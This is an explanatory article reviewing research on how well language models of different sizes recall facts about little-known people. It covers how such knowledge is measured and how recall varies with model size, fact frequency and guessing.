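# How a language model's knowledge of little-known people depends on its size

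## What does it mean for a language model to know a person?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, many of which can state that Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris without looking it up. When asked where a lower-league footballer or a retired dentist was born, they may name the wrong town or refuse to answer. Models vary greatly in size, and small ones can state facts about fewer people than large ones. This difference affects how far anyone can rely on a small model. It also affects privacy, since a model poses less risk to people it has no information about. Assessing either effect depends on what it means for a model to "know" someone and on how researchers check.

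### Parameters and training

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text so far. A model's size is its number of parameters, which ranges from a few hundred million to a trillion or more. A dense model uses all of its parameters for each token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them and so has both a total parameter count and a smaller active count.

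Developers set the parameters by training. They start from random values and run the model over a training corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from the web. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that actually comes next, the loss is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The training program then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process on more text.

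A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. The training corpus contains sentences about where Simone de Beauvoir was born, and parameters that make "Paris" likely at that point in the sentence give a lower loss than parameters that spread the probability over every city in France. After training on enough of these sentences, in enough different wordings, the model gives the right city when asked where she was born. This is what it means for a fact to be "in the weights" (the parameters). A developer can't look up or delete the fact as a single entry, because the association is spread over parameters that serve many other purposes.

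*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) represents a fact about a person as a triple of person, property and value, such as (Simone de Beauvoir, place of birth, Paris). Separating facts this way is useful because a model can store someone's occupation but not their birthplace. Recall here means producing the correct value from the model's parameters alone, without search or a supplied document.

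Common facts are easier for a model to learn than rare ones. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that a fact's expected influence on the parameters during training is proportional to how often it occurs in the corpus. When a fact is rare, the model often does better to predict a generic continuation that suits most people than to learn the fact. A model also has limited capacity, usually given in bits per parameter.

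### The long tail

Most people named in a training corpus are mentioned only rarely. According to Badhe and colleagues, facts in web text approximately follow Zipf's law or a similar heavy-tailed pattern, in which a few items are very frequent and most are rare. In the simplest form of Zipf's law, frequency is inversely proportional to rank, so the tenth most frequent item occurs a tenth as often as the first. In real collections, frequency can fall faster with rank. The table uses invented figures for a corpus in which one million documents name the most famous person. The middle column follows the simple law, and the right-hand column divides one million by rank to the power 1.2.

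| Rank of the person | Documents, simple law | Documents, steeper law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 250 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 16 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | fewer than 1 |

If a million people are named in the corpus and the simple law holds, the top thousand receive 52% of the mentions. The bottom 900,000, known as the long tail, share 16%, an average of two to three documents each.

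A person's mention count is the number of documents that name them, and a fact's mention count is the number that state it. These counts can differ widely. Five hundred pages of match results may name a footballer while only two give the player's birthplace. Each time the model is trained on a statement of a fact, in any wording, counts as one exposure. The number of exposures can differ from the fact's mention count because a page can repeat the fact and developers can train on the same text more than once. Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, reduces the number of exposures.

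Few researchers count mentions directly, because linking every name in billions of tokens to the right person takes a great deal of computation and gives noisy results, and some developers do not release their corpora. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) instead uses monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often the web discusses someone. Staufer combines page views with the length of the person's Wikipedia article and the number of languages it exists in. These proxies are sensible, but the "little-known people" in such experiments are mostly people with a Wikipedia page, so the results rarely cover someone without one, such as a typical dentist.

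### Recalling, reproducing and guessing

A model can produce a true statement about someone in different ways. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) separates two of them using documents about invented people and events, which no model could have been trained on elsewhere. Factual memorisation means that the model can answer newly worded questions about a fact it has seen only inside documents. Verbatim memorisation means that the model can continue a training text word for word from its opening. Models very often learn a fact without being able to reproduce any passage that contains it, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the conditions that favour one kind of memorisation may not favour the other.

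Whether a model answers a question about a person correctly can depend on which name the question uses. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked about the same person under different names. Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. It also got the sport of José García Castro wrong, but answered correctly when he was called Pepillo II. In a preliminary check, 23.7% of such pairs were answered correctly under one name and incorrectly under the other. Changes in spelling or punctuation did less harm than aliases and abbreviations. A wrong answer may therefore show only that the question used the wrong name.

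The other complication is that a model can guess the right answer from a person's name. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, imagine a quiz contestant who correctly says that the actor Jean Marais spoke French as a native language, and then says "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The contestant scores 50% but may have known nothing about either man. BERT, an early Google language model, gave the same two answers. Poerner and colleagues then filtered a standard set of test questions, dropping those whose answer appeared in the name (who makes the Apple Watch?) and those where BERT associated the person's first name or surname with the right answer. The second filter alone removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality. With both filters on, the smaller version of BERT fell from 29.2% right to 20.2%.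 The filters show that BERT could have guessed an answer, not that it did, and it may well have stored Jean Marais's native language in its parameters too.

The problem persisted after BERT. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) lists what it calls "absent yet predictable" facts, such as Pierre Blanchar's native language being French. Names predict nationality reliably enough that *NameBERT* (2026) treats the prediction as a task in its own right. *NameBERT* was also applied to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. When GPT-4o was asked to name a person and got it wrong, the wrong names were spread over national and ethnic groups in much the same way as the right ones. A fabrication, meaning a false statement in place of a fact the model cannot recall, may therefore look plausible.

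### Measuring knowledge of a person

The most direct way to test whether a model knows a person is to ask it questions about them. *When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from triples in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database of structured facts. The questions cover 16 kinds of relationship, such as occupation or place of birth. The model answers in its own words, and the answer counts as right if any part of it exactly matches an accepted value. This rule is generous, since an answer listing three cities passes if one is correct. The score also includes lucky guesses: for relationships like country, accuracy was high even for obscure subjects.

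Free answers can also understate what a model knows, because they depend on how the question is phrased and how tokens are picked from the model's probabilities. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that the right answer is often among the likely candidates when the model gives a wrong one or says "unsure". Refusals, in which the model declines or says it does not know, make scores hard to compare, because accuracy can be calculated over all questions or only those attempted. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) put 1,000 short factual questions on many subjects to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, which declined 81% of them. It got 3.4% of all the questions right, or 18% of those it attempted. A version trained further so that it answered everything got 4.9% right, so the refusals seem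 to have hidden little knowledge in this case.

Ranking avoids the refusals, because the researcher reads off the probabilities and the model never has to answer. The questions that Poerner and colleagues filtered came from an early example, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), which had BERT fill in blanks. For the native language of the Indian actor Mammootty, the larger BERT put Malayalam first, which is correct, followed by Tamil and Telugu. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned ranking into a definition of knowledge. Pair each right answer with each plausible wrong one, and score the pairs:

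K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

A model that ranks the true spouse above three of four false candidates has K = 0.75 for that question. K for the fact is the average over different phrasings of the question, and K = 1 is perfect knowledge.

How much a model's preference for the right answer shows depends on the wrong answers it is compared with. Gekhman and colleagues note that "married to" has some eight billion candidates, and that a random draw yields mostly names that any method would reject. They use the model's own wrong answers instead, which are harder to rule out. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses random false answers. It reports that small models that almost never produced the right answer on some topics still preferred it to a false one at least 50% of the time, and takes this as a sign that their parameters favour the truth. But guessing between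 two options would also be right about 50% of the time, so only scores clearly above that would be evidence.

Staufer sets a higher bar, with 100 false values for each true one, so that blind luck succeeds about once in 101 tries. The method also tries to remove name-based guessing. It takes the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the loss from training summed over a whole test sentence, and compares the real name with a generic subject ("this person") and with scrambled look-alikes such as "Enaj Doe" for Jane Doe. At the setting Staufer uses, the generic terms cancel, and the score of a value comes down to

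score = average NLL with the look-alike names − NLL with the real name

The method picks the value with the highest score. A surname that merely sounds French should make "French" more likely for the look-alikes too, so the sound should not raise the score. It is doubtful that "Eod" keeps the associations of "Doe", so the correction is probably partial.

The researcher still has to decide what counts as success. Staufer words each statement in 11 ways. Strict scoring requires the true value to rank first in all of them, while lenient scoring requires it in only one. For well-known people and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, lenient scoring gives over 80% for every property tested, while the reported strict average is 38.8%. Lenient scoring also gives the model 11 chances to succeed by luck. Neither method shows whether a user would see the fact, because the true value can rank above 100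 alternatives and still not be what the model writes.

Asking for biographies is closer to ordinary use. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) prompted models to write a short biography of each of 183 people, split each text into single claims, and checked every claim against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the people for whom the model wrote something. Because the score measures only precision, a model can do well by refusing whenever the person is obscure or by writing very little, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case in which the model with the highest precision on biographies averaged less than one claim per person. The original model, before their additional training, scored slightly lower but averaged 12 supported claims per person.

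The claims can also be uninformative. *Core* (2024) tests such scores with sentences like "Kalki Koechlin is a person that exists", which are true of anyone. Other claims are true, but of someone else. In an example from *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024), a Llama model wrote a biography that combined the birth date of a swimmer with the death date of a football player, both named Dick Hanley. Every claim had support somewhere in Wikipedia, so the text scored 100%. The model was given search results, so the example shows a flaw in the scoring method rather than in the model's memory, but namesakes are just as much of a problem when a model writes from memory.

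For little-known people, the opposite error may matter more, where a true claim counts as false because the checker cannot confirm it. When Amatya and colleagues checked claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for the models that wrote at length. Two of the researchers audited the automatic checker and found that it was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Wrong rejections are likely to be more common when less has been written about a person. *Beyond Precision* (2026) complements precision by collecting the relevant facts first and measuring how many of them the answer covers. It calls this "factual recall", but this is coverage in one answer, not recall as defined above.

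To test verbatim memorisation, a researcher gives the model the opening of a text from its training corpus and checks whether it produces the rest. Kirchenbauer and colleagues ask for the last 50 tokens. This test requires access to the corpus, and it can overstate memory when the opening gives the answer away. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. They measured the overlap between prompt and target as the length of the longest string the two share, divided by the length of the target. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it completed correctly and 0.50 for those it missed. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed in a digit or two.

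Luo and colleagues conclude that most of this apparent leakage is pattern completion, and would count only successes with little overlap. That is a fair standard for proving memorisation, but it will miss some cases, because a model can have memorised an address that is also easy to guess from its owner's name. Completion tests also miss much other knowledge. A model may fail to continue the one page that mentions a footballer's birthplace but still name the town when asked.

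## How does recall of little-known people change with model size?

Two groups of researchers studied this question independently in 2022, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One group found that larger models get steadily better at rare facts, while the other found that size hardly helps with the rarest ones. Both groups asked about places, films and other things as well as people, so their results bear on little-known people only indirectly, but much of the later work builds on them.

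### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, asked how many training documents are relevant to each fact a model can recall. They took questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and used a program to identify the people, places and things named in the questions and answers. They then paired the subject of each question with its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They ran the same program over 2.1 terabytes of training text and counted the documents that name both members of each pair.

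The result only approximates how often the fact is mentioned, because a page can name Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions, 33% of those documents had enough information to answer the question and another 27% had some relevant information.

This rough count predicts recall well. The largest model in BLOOM, a family of open models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when ten documents named both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when ten thousand did. Counting all documents that name the subject predicted accuracy less well, and that count did not correlate with accuracy at all among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. Recall of the footballer's birthplace therefore depends on the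 two pages that name both the footballer and the birthplace, rather than on the five hundred match reports that name the footballer.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether rare questions might simply be harder by looking at how people did on them. Human raters who could see the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the rarest questions, while the models were least accurate on them. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered web corpus. They then sampled 100 questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document that named both the entity in the question and the answer, and trained a second model on the remaining 70% or so of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. This is good evidence that the documents cause the recall, at least for common facts. The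 experiment could show very little about rare facts, because the first model mostly got those questions wrong even with the documents.

To isolate the effect of size, Kandpal and colleagues took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 supporting documents and plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of its parameter count. The points lie almost on a straight line (R² = 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit):

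accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of parameters)

Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds the same number of percentage points, b. If the line continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM, to match the accuracy of humans or of a strong specialised system. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ instead, and the estimate varied with the question set and the model family.

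Neither number is very useful as a forecast, because the line extends far beyond the data and the target is hard for a model answering from memory, since the human raters could see the text. The slope is more useful. It shows that, within one model family, larger models recalled more of the facts that had fewer than 100 supporting documents.

Kandpal and colleagues also doubted that collecting more text would help much. They counted the documents relevant to each TriviaQA question in five corpora, which different teams had assembled in different ways. The counts were closely correlated across corpora, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one web corpus tends to be rare in the others too.

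### The least popular questions

*When Not to Trust Language Models* reports a less encouraging result with PopQA, the question set that sorts its subjects by monthly Wikipedia page views. It covers ten models, from 1.3 billion parameters up to GPT-3, an OpenAI model with about 175 billion. Larger models clearly did better overall. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. But most of the improvement came from subjects with more than 10,000 views a month. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo scored 15%, the 20-billion-parameter version 16%, and GPT-3, roughly thirty times larger than the 6-billion-parameter model, 19%.

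The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-3, which was given no example questions, to save money, while the other models were given 15. But the contrast with the popular questions is too large for the missing examples to explain.

Some of the 15% is probably guesswork, mostly on questions about a subject's country. Occupations, authors and film directors are harder to guess, and accuracy on those questions was fairly low. For the larger models, it also often depended strongly on popularity. If a small model can guess a country from a name about as well as a large one, questions about country will raise both models' scores and make the line for obscure subjects flatter than it would be if it measured only recall.

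Popularity also mattered more as models grew. Its correlation with correct answers was about 0.1 for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo and about 0.4 for GPT-3. This may be because the smallest models recall little about anyone, and extra parameters first add knowledge of famous subjects.

### How both results can hold

"Rare" means different things in the two studies. Kandpal and colleagues' rare questions come from a collection dominated by popular subjects, so a fact supported by few documents may still be about someone famous. PopQA draws its facts from Wikidata at random, and its 4,000 least popular questions include subjects that hardly anyone looks up.

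*When Not to Trust Language Models* suggests how these results fit together. Larger models reliably recall less popular subjects, but at practical sizes the popularity threshold does not move far into the long tail. To use invented figures, a small model might recall people with more than 10,000 page views a month, and a model ten times larger might recall people with more than 3,000. If the rarest people in a test have 5,000 views, the larger model will recall them much better, but if they have 50, it will do no better than the small one. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) supports this with results from 16 dense models, whose recall follows an S-shaped curve in size and frequency combined, with a flat floor at the bottom.

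*Memory vs. Context?* sorts countries into ten groups by frequency and finds both patterns. The table gives recall, in per cent, for the rarest and the most frequent group. GPT-2 is a family of OpenAI models from 2019, the largest of which has 1.5 billion parameters. Ministral-3 is a much newer family from the French company Mistral.

| Model | Rarest tenth | Most frequent tenth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 8.8 | 5.8 |
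| GPT-2 medium | 4.4 | 9.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 4.9 | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 5.8 | 54.7 |
| Ministral-3 3B | 16.6 | 39.1 |
| Ministral-3 8B | 24.5 | 51.7 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 32.4 | 80.8 |

Larger GPT-2 models scored much higher than smaller ones on the most frequently mentioned countries but no higher on the rarest, which matches the PopQA result. In Ministral-3, the score for the rarest countries also rose with size, roughly doubling between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Even a rarely mentioned country gets far more coverage than most people do, so models would presumably need to be larger to show the same improvement on little-known people.

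The largest current models can recall many little-known facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on long-tail facts for which sources document more than one answer. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave the complete set of answers 5.48% of the time on average, while the best model with more than a trillion parameters did so 52.38% of the time. The three strongest models gave at least one correct answer in more than 97% of cases. These models differ from BLOOM in much more than size, and the questions are different too, but the result makes it hard to believe that rare facts in general require 10¹⁵ parameters or more. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) goes further and argues that frontier models already store most rare facts and mainly have trouble recalling them.

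### Two hundred people

None of these studies is about people alone. Staufer's study, which uses a dataset called WikiMem, comes closest to the question. Staufer drew 200 people at random from Wikidata, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. The study ranked true values against false ones, in 11 wordings, for five attributes: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. The 15 models come from four families and range from 410 million to 70 billion parameters. Staufer ran all of them in compressed form after finding that compression made a negligible difference.

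The table shows the results for nine of the models. The second column is the average recall score for the lesser-known people. The other two give the number of people, out of 100, for whom the model recalled none of the attributes.

| Model | Score, lesser-known (%) | No attribute recalled, lesser-known | No attribute recalled, well-known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 4.4 | 31 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.7 | 7 | 0 |
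| Pythia-12B | 9.5 | 17 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.7 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 18.3 | 9 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.4 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 5 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.5 | 23 | 3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 6.9 | 46 | 13 |

Every model scored substantially higher for the well-known people than for the others. Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.8% against 22.4%, and Mistral 7B scored 29.0% against 13.5%.

The effect of size is much less consistent. Pythia gives the cleanest comparison, because its developers trained every size on the same data in the same way. From 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, its score for lesser-known people rose from 4.4% to 11.7%, and the number of people about whom it recalled nothing fell from 31 to 7. The 12-billion-parameter version did worse than the 6.9-billion-parameter one on both measures. Llama's score fell from 22.4% at 8 billion parameters to 18.7% at 70 billion.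 Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, scored about half as much as the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and less than the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. In the Qwen3 family, the larger model scored higher. It is a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters out of 30 billion, so its lead over the dense 8-billion-parameter version hints that total size matters more than active size, though a single pair of models is too little evidence to be sure.

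Staufer suggests that beyond a certain size models may not store more facts but do hold them with greater certainty. The evidence is a second measure, called strength. It is the number of standard deviations by which the true value's lead over the best false one exceeds the average lead among all the candidates. Strength rose from 2.73 for the smallest Pythia to 3.77 for the largest Llama. However, strength is measured only when the true value ranks first, so a model that lost the facts it was least certain of would also show a higher average. The increase does not have to mean greater certainty about the same facts.

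Chance may explain part of the drop in Llama's score. Staufer gives no margins of error. If people's individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess, an average over 100 people would have a standard error of 2 points, and a gap of 3.8 points between two models would not be surprising. The uncertainty in the gap could be smaller, since both models were tested on the same 100 people.

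The scoring rule also makes the figures harder to interpret. The paper describes the score as the percentage of wordings in which the true value ranks first, but it also says that a fact does not count if even one wording fails. A fact that succeeds in 10 of the 11 wordings would score 91% under the first rule and zero under the second. Under either rule, a model's score can fall because it is less consistent across wordings, even if it still knows the same facts.

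Lenient scoring would help separate lost facts from inconsistently ranked ones, but Staufer reports it only for the well-known people and the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Without lenient scores for lesser-known people at both sizes, we can't tell whether the 70-billion-parameter Llama recalled fewer facts or just ranked them less consistently.

Other evidence also suggests that the score reflects more than stored facts. The versions of each model trained further to follow instructions scored higher on every attribute except sex or gender, although such training is unlikely to teach a model where an obscure person was born. Staufer also warns that some test sentences are stilted because they follow Wikidata's labels, and that a model may prefer a false value because it fits the grammar better. Larger models could plausibly be more sensitive to grammatical fit.

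The choice of attributes also matters, because occupation is the only one of the five that is hard to guess from a name. Any guessing that remains after Staufer's correction with scrambled names helps small and large models alike. It also makes up more of the score for little-known people, so it would hide some of the effect of model size for them.

Sex or gender shows the opposite problem. It is the easiest of the five attributes to guess from a first name, yet scores for it were low, and close to zero in the instruction-trained Llama 8B. Staufer suspects that added safety constraints lowered the scores. A test with 100 alternatives may also be poorly suited to an attribute with so few common values. Either way, the low scores pull down the averages for reasons unrelated to memory.

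Staufer checked the Mistral Small result by hand, asking the chat version about five of the lesser-known people and adding hints from their Wikipedia pages. It produced only generalities, which may mean that Mistral had filtered or deduplicated the training corpus. That explanation is plausible, but Staufer tested only five people. The model also did worse than its 7-billion-parameter relative on the well-known people (19.4% against 29.0%), so the problem was not limited to obscure names.

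WikiMem is therefore decent evidence that a model with a few hundred million parameters recalls much less about little-known people than one with seven billion. It is poor evidence about differences above that size, so it does not justify concluding that a 70-billion-parameter model knows fewer obscure people than an 8-billion-parameter one.

### Biographies by rarity

A biography is closer to what a user might ask for. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) scored biographies of people of different rarity. The paper describes a way to stop a large model from copying copyrighted text by keeping its output close to that of a small model trained only on openly licensed text. The researchers suspected that this would also suppress true facts about obscure people that only the large model had learned, so they scored each model on its own too.

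One test used the 183 people from *FActScore*, which labels each person on a scale from very rare to very frequent. The prompt told the model to include only facts it was confident in, and the score is the share of claims that Google search results support. TinyComma, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored 9.4%. Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same kind of text, scored 15.6%, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 52.0%.

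TinyComma, at the small end of this range, did about equally poorly in every rarity group, including the most frequent names. The 70-billion-parameter Llama, at the large end, did much better on frequent names than on rare ones, where it was unreliable. The gap between the models was therefore widest for famous people, which fits the PopQA finding that popularity matters more as models grow.

The sample outputs illustrate such a low score. Asked about IU, a South Korean singer and actress, TinyComma described an American man who belonged to the Black Eyed Peas, while Llama named the right country and several of her albums. Comma 7B described the novelist Alma Katsu as a Japanese-American artist born in 1894, perhaps because of her surname. Llama identified her as a novelist and named her first book, *The Taker*.

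These models differ in training data as well as size. He and colleagues trained TinyComma on about 170 billion tokens, while Comma saw 2 trillion, and Llama's corpus was not limited to openly licensed text. But in the last stage of training, 70% of TinyComma's data came from Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, so it was probably trained on text about many of these people and retained very little of it.

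Llama may score lower on rare names than on frequent ones partly because the checker wrongly rejects true claims about obscure people. This cannot explain TinyComma's failure on famous people, because supporting pages about them are easy to find.

### Predicting recall from the corpus

If recall depends on size and frequency, it should be possible to predict it before training a model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, propose a predictor called Size-dependent Mutual Information, or SMI. It starts from three shares of the training documents: those that name the subject, P(s), those that name the answer, P(o), and those that name both, P(s,o). With Φ for the number of parameters, the calculation is

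I = P(s,o) × log₂[P(s,o) ÷ (P(s) × P(o))]

MI = log₂ I, rescaled to run from 0 to 1

SMI = MI^(1 + 1/log₂ Φ)

The ratio inside the first formula compares how often the two names occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. It increases with what Jiang and colleagues call specificity. Liis Lemsalu, an Estonian singer, appears in only 307 passages of the corpus, but 160 of them also mention Estonia, and the model they tested gave her citizenship correctly in 57% of attempts. Paris and Europe occur together in nearly 3.8 million passages, yet the model completed "Paris is located in" with "Europe" only 4.3% of the time.

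These examples somewhat exaggerate the point. "France" is a good answer about Paris that the test counts as wrong, and Lemsalu is a recognisably Estonian name, so the model may have guessed from it.

Jiang and colleagues tested SMI on 24 models with 14 million to 176 billion parameters, three of which they trained themselves. They asked each model about some 12,700 facts, including birthplaces, occupations and citizenships, with 20 attempts at each of 20 wordings, or 400 answers per fact. For each model, they then fitted a straight line relating accuracy to SMI. R² is between 0.72 and 0.87 for models above a billion parameters. The fit is poorer for smaller models, with an R² of 0.38 for Pythia-14M, 0.53 for Pythia-160M and 0.59 for the smallest BLOOM, although Pythia-410M nearly matches the larger models at 0.71.

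The fit is probably poor because the smallest models recall almost nothing, which leaves hardly any variation in recall for frequency to explain. For 95% of the facts, the 14-million-parameter Pythia succeeded in less than a fifth of its attempts. It succeeded in at least four fifths of its attempts for 598 facts, and only seven facts fell in between. The four smallest Pythia models all have 598 facts in that top group, so these are probably questions that give away their own answers.

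Among the fifth of facts whose two names occur together least often, the group most relevant to little-known people, Kandpal and colleagues' count of shared documents barely predicted what Pythia-12B recalled (R² of 0.05), while SMI still reached 0.76. The count can distinguish a rare fact from a common one, but it is little help in predicting which of two rare facts a model will recall. That seems to depend more on how exclusively a name goes with the answer.

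SMI accounts less well for model size. For a fact with an MI of 0.5, the formula gives 0.489 for a model with one billion parameters and 0.491 for one with 176 billion. Adding the size term raised R² by only 0.003 to 0.004 on average. A larger gain was hardly possible because each line covers a single model, whose size is constant. The high R² values are therefore evidence about frequency and specificity, but provide almost no evidence about how recall grows with parameter count.

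The fits are also less precise than they look. Jiang and colleagues grouped facts with similar scores and averaged their accuracy before fitting the line, which removes much of the scatter. For single facts, the mean squared error of about 0.075 corresponds to a typical error of about 27 percentage points. SMI can describe a model's accuracy on a large group of facts, but it can't predict with much confidence whether the model will recall one person's birthplace.

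We can answer the question about size more simply and directly with the same data. Jiang and colleagues report how many facts fall into each band of accuracy, so we can calculate the share of facts that a model gets right in at least a fifth of its attempts.

| Model | Facts recalled in at least a fifth of attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 4.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 12.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 17.4 |
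| Pythia-2.8B | 21.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 24.3 |
| Pythia-12B | 26.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues' own 7B | 38.9 |
| Jiang and colleagues' own 13B | 38.9 |
| BLOOM-176B | 34.3 |

In the Pythia models, which differ only in size, recall keeps rising up to 12 billion parameters, though more slowly towards the end. This test, which has many times more facts than WikiMem's, does not show the dip that WikiMem found at 12 billion.

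Size predicts recall much less well between model families. Jiang and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on filtered English web pages and Wikipedia, and it recalled slightly more than BLOOM, which is 25 times larger. BLOOM's corpus covers 46 natural languages, so its parameters had to store a great deal besides English facts. Jiang and colleagues take BLOOM's low average accuracy, just under 20%, as a sign that scaling brings diminishing returns. But BLOOM is the only model they tested above 20 billion parameters, so its low accuracy could just as easily be due to its corpus as to its size.

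## How obscure a fact can a model of a given size recall?

Jiang and colleagues tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters, so their data can't show how obscure a fact a really large model can recall. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put 1,400 factual questions to many larger models. The questions come in seven tiers of obscurity, and 345 of them are about computer-science researchers. The main analysis covers 93 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Li released the paper in April 2026 and revised it after two outside researchers re-ran the analysis and found serious problems, so the revised figures are more reliable.

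### Seven tiers of questions

Li sorted the questions into tiers using six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the tier 3 landmark answers it correctly and the tier 2 landmark does not. Tier 7 contains the questions that none of the six answered correctly. If a smaller landmark got a question right and a larger one got it wrong, Li dropped the question as probably ambiguous, which removed about 15% of the candidates.

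| Tier | Landmark | Parameters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | Who composed the *Enigma Variations*? |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | When was Hunan Normal University founded? |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | What is Peter Druschel's field within computer science? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? |
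| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | When was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? |
| 7 | none | – | In what country is Tadekho Hill? |

The tiers are based on which questions these six models could answer, so they only roughly track how obscure the facts are. Tier 3 also includes the date of the Battle of Hastings, for example, though it is well known. All five landmark models of known size come from Chinese companies, and using American or European models might have put the questions in different tiers.

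OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. About 82% of its candidate questions fell in the first two tiers, whatever difficulty Li asked for, so Li needed other sources for the harder ones. Wikidata supplied 557 questions, many about the founding years of universities, museums, bridges and towns. The 345 questions about researchers came from databases of academic publications, and Li wrote the rest by hand or took them from earlier versions of the set.

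Questions about the researchers make up 43% of tiers 5 to 7. Li sampled the researchers by number of citations, from 10 to 50 up to tens of thousands, although citations are only a rough guide to whether a model will recognise someone. Li left out machine-learning researchers because their work is probably overrepresented in training corpora. In each question, Li asks for the person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work, and tells the model to say so if it doesn't know the person.

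### Scoring and guessing

Another model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, marks the answers. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal scores 0. For questions about researchers, an answer that names the right subfield scores 0.5, or 1 if it also gives a correct supporting detail. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores.

Models can earn some of the half marks by guessing. Of the 345 researchers, 62 work in computer security, so a model that always gave that answer would score about 9% on these questions without knowing anyone. The effect of guessing is visible in tier 7, where SmolLM2-360M, with 360 million parameters, scored 18% and Kimi K2, with a trillion, scored 12%. The smaller model almost never refused to answer, and it is very unlikely to know more of these obscure facts than a model nearly three thousand times its size.

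Li acknowledges that lucky guesses contribute to the tier 7 scores and that nine of the tier's questions are too easy to belong there. The best closed models score 22% to 28%, probably in part through real knowledge. But a score of about 10% in the hardest tiers is poor evidence that a model recalls anything.

### What each size can recall

Across the 93 open models, the overall score rises by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. With N for the number of parameters in billions, the fitted line is

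score (%) = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀ N

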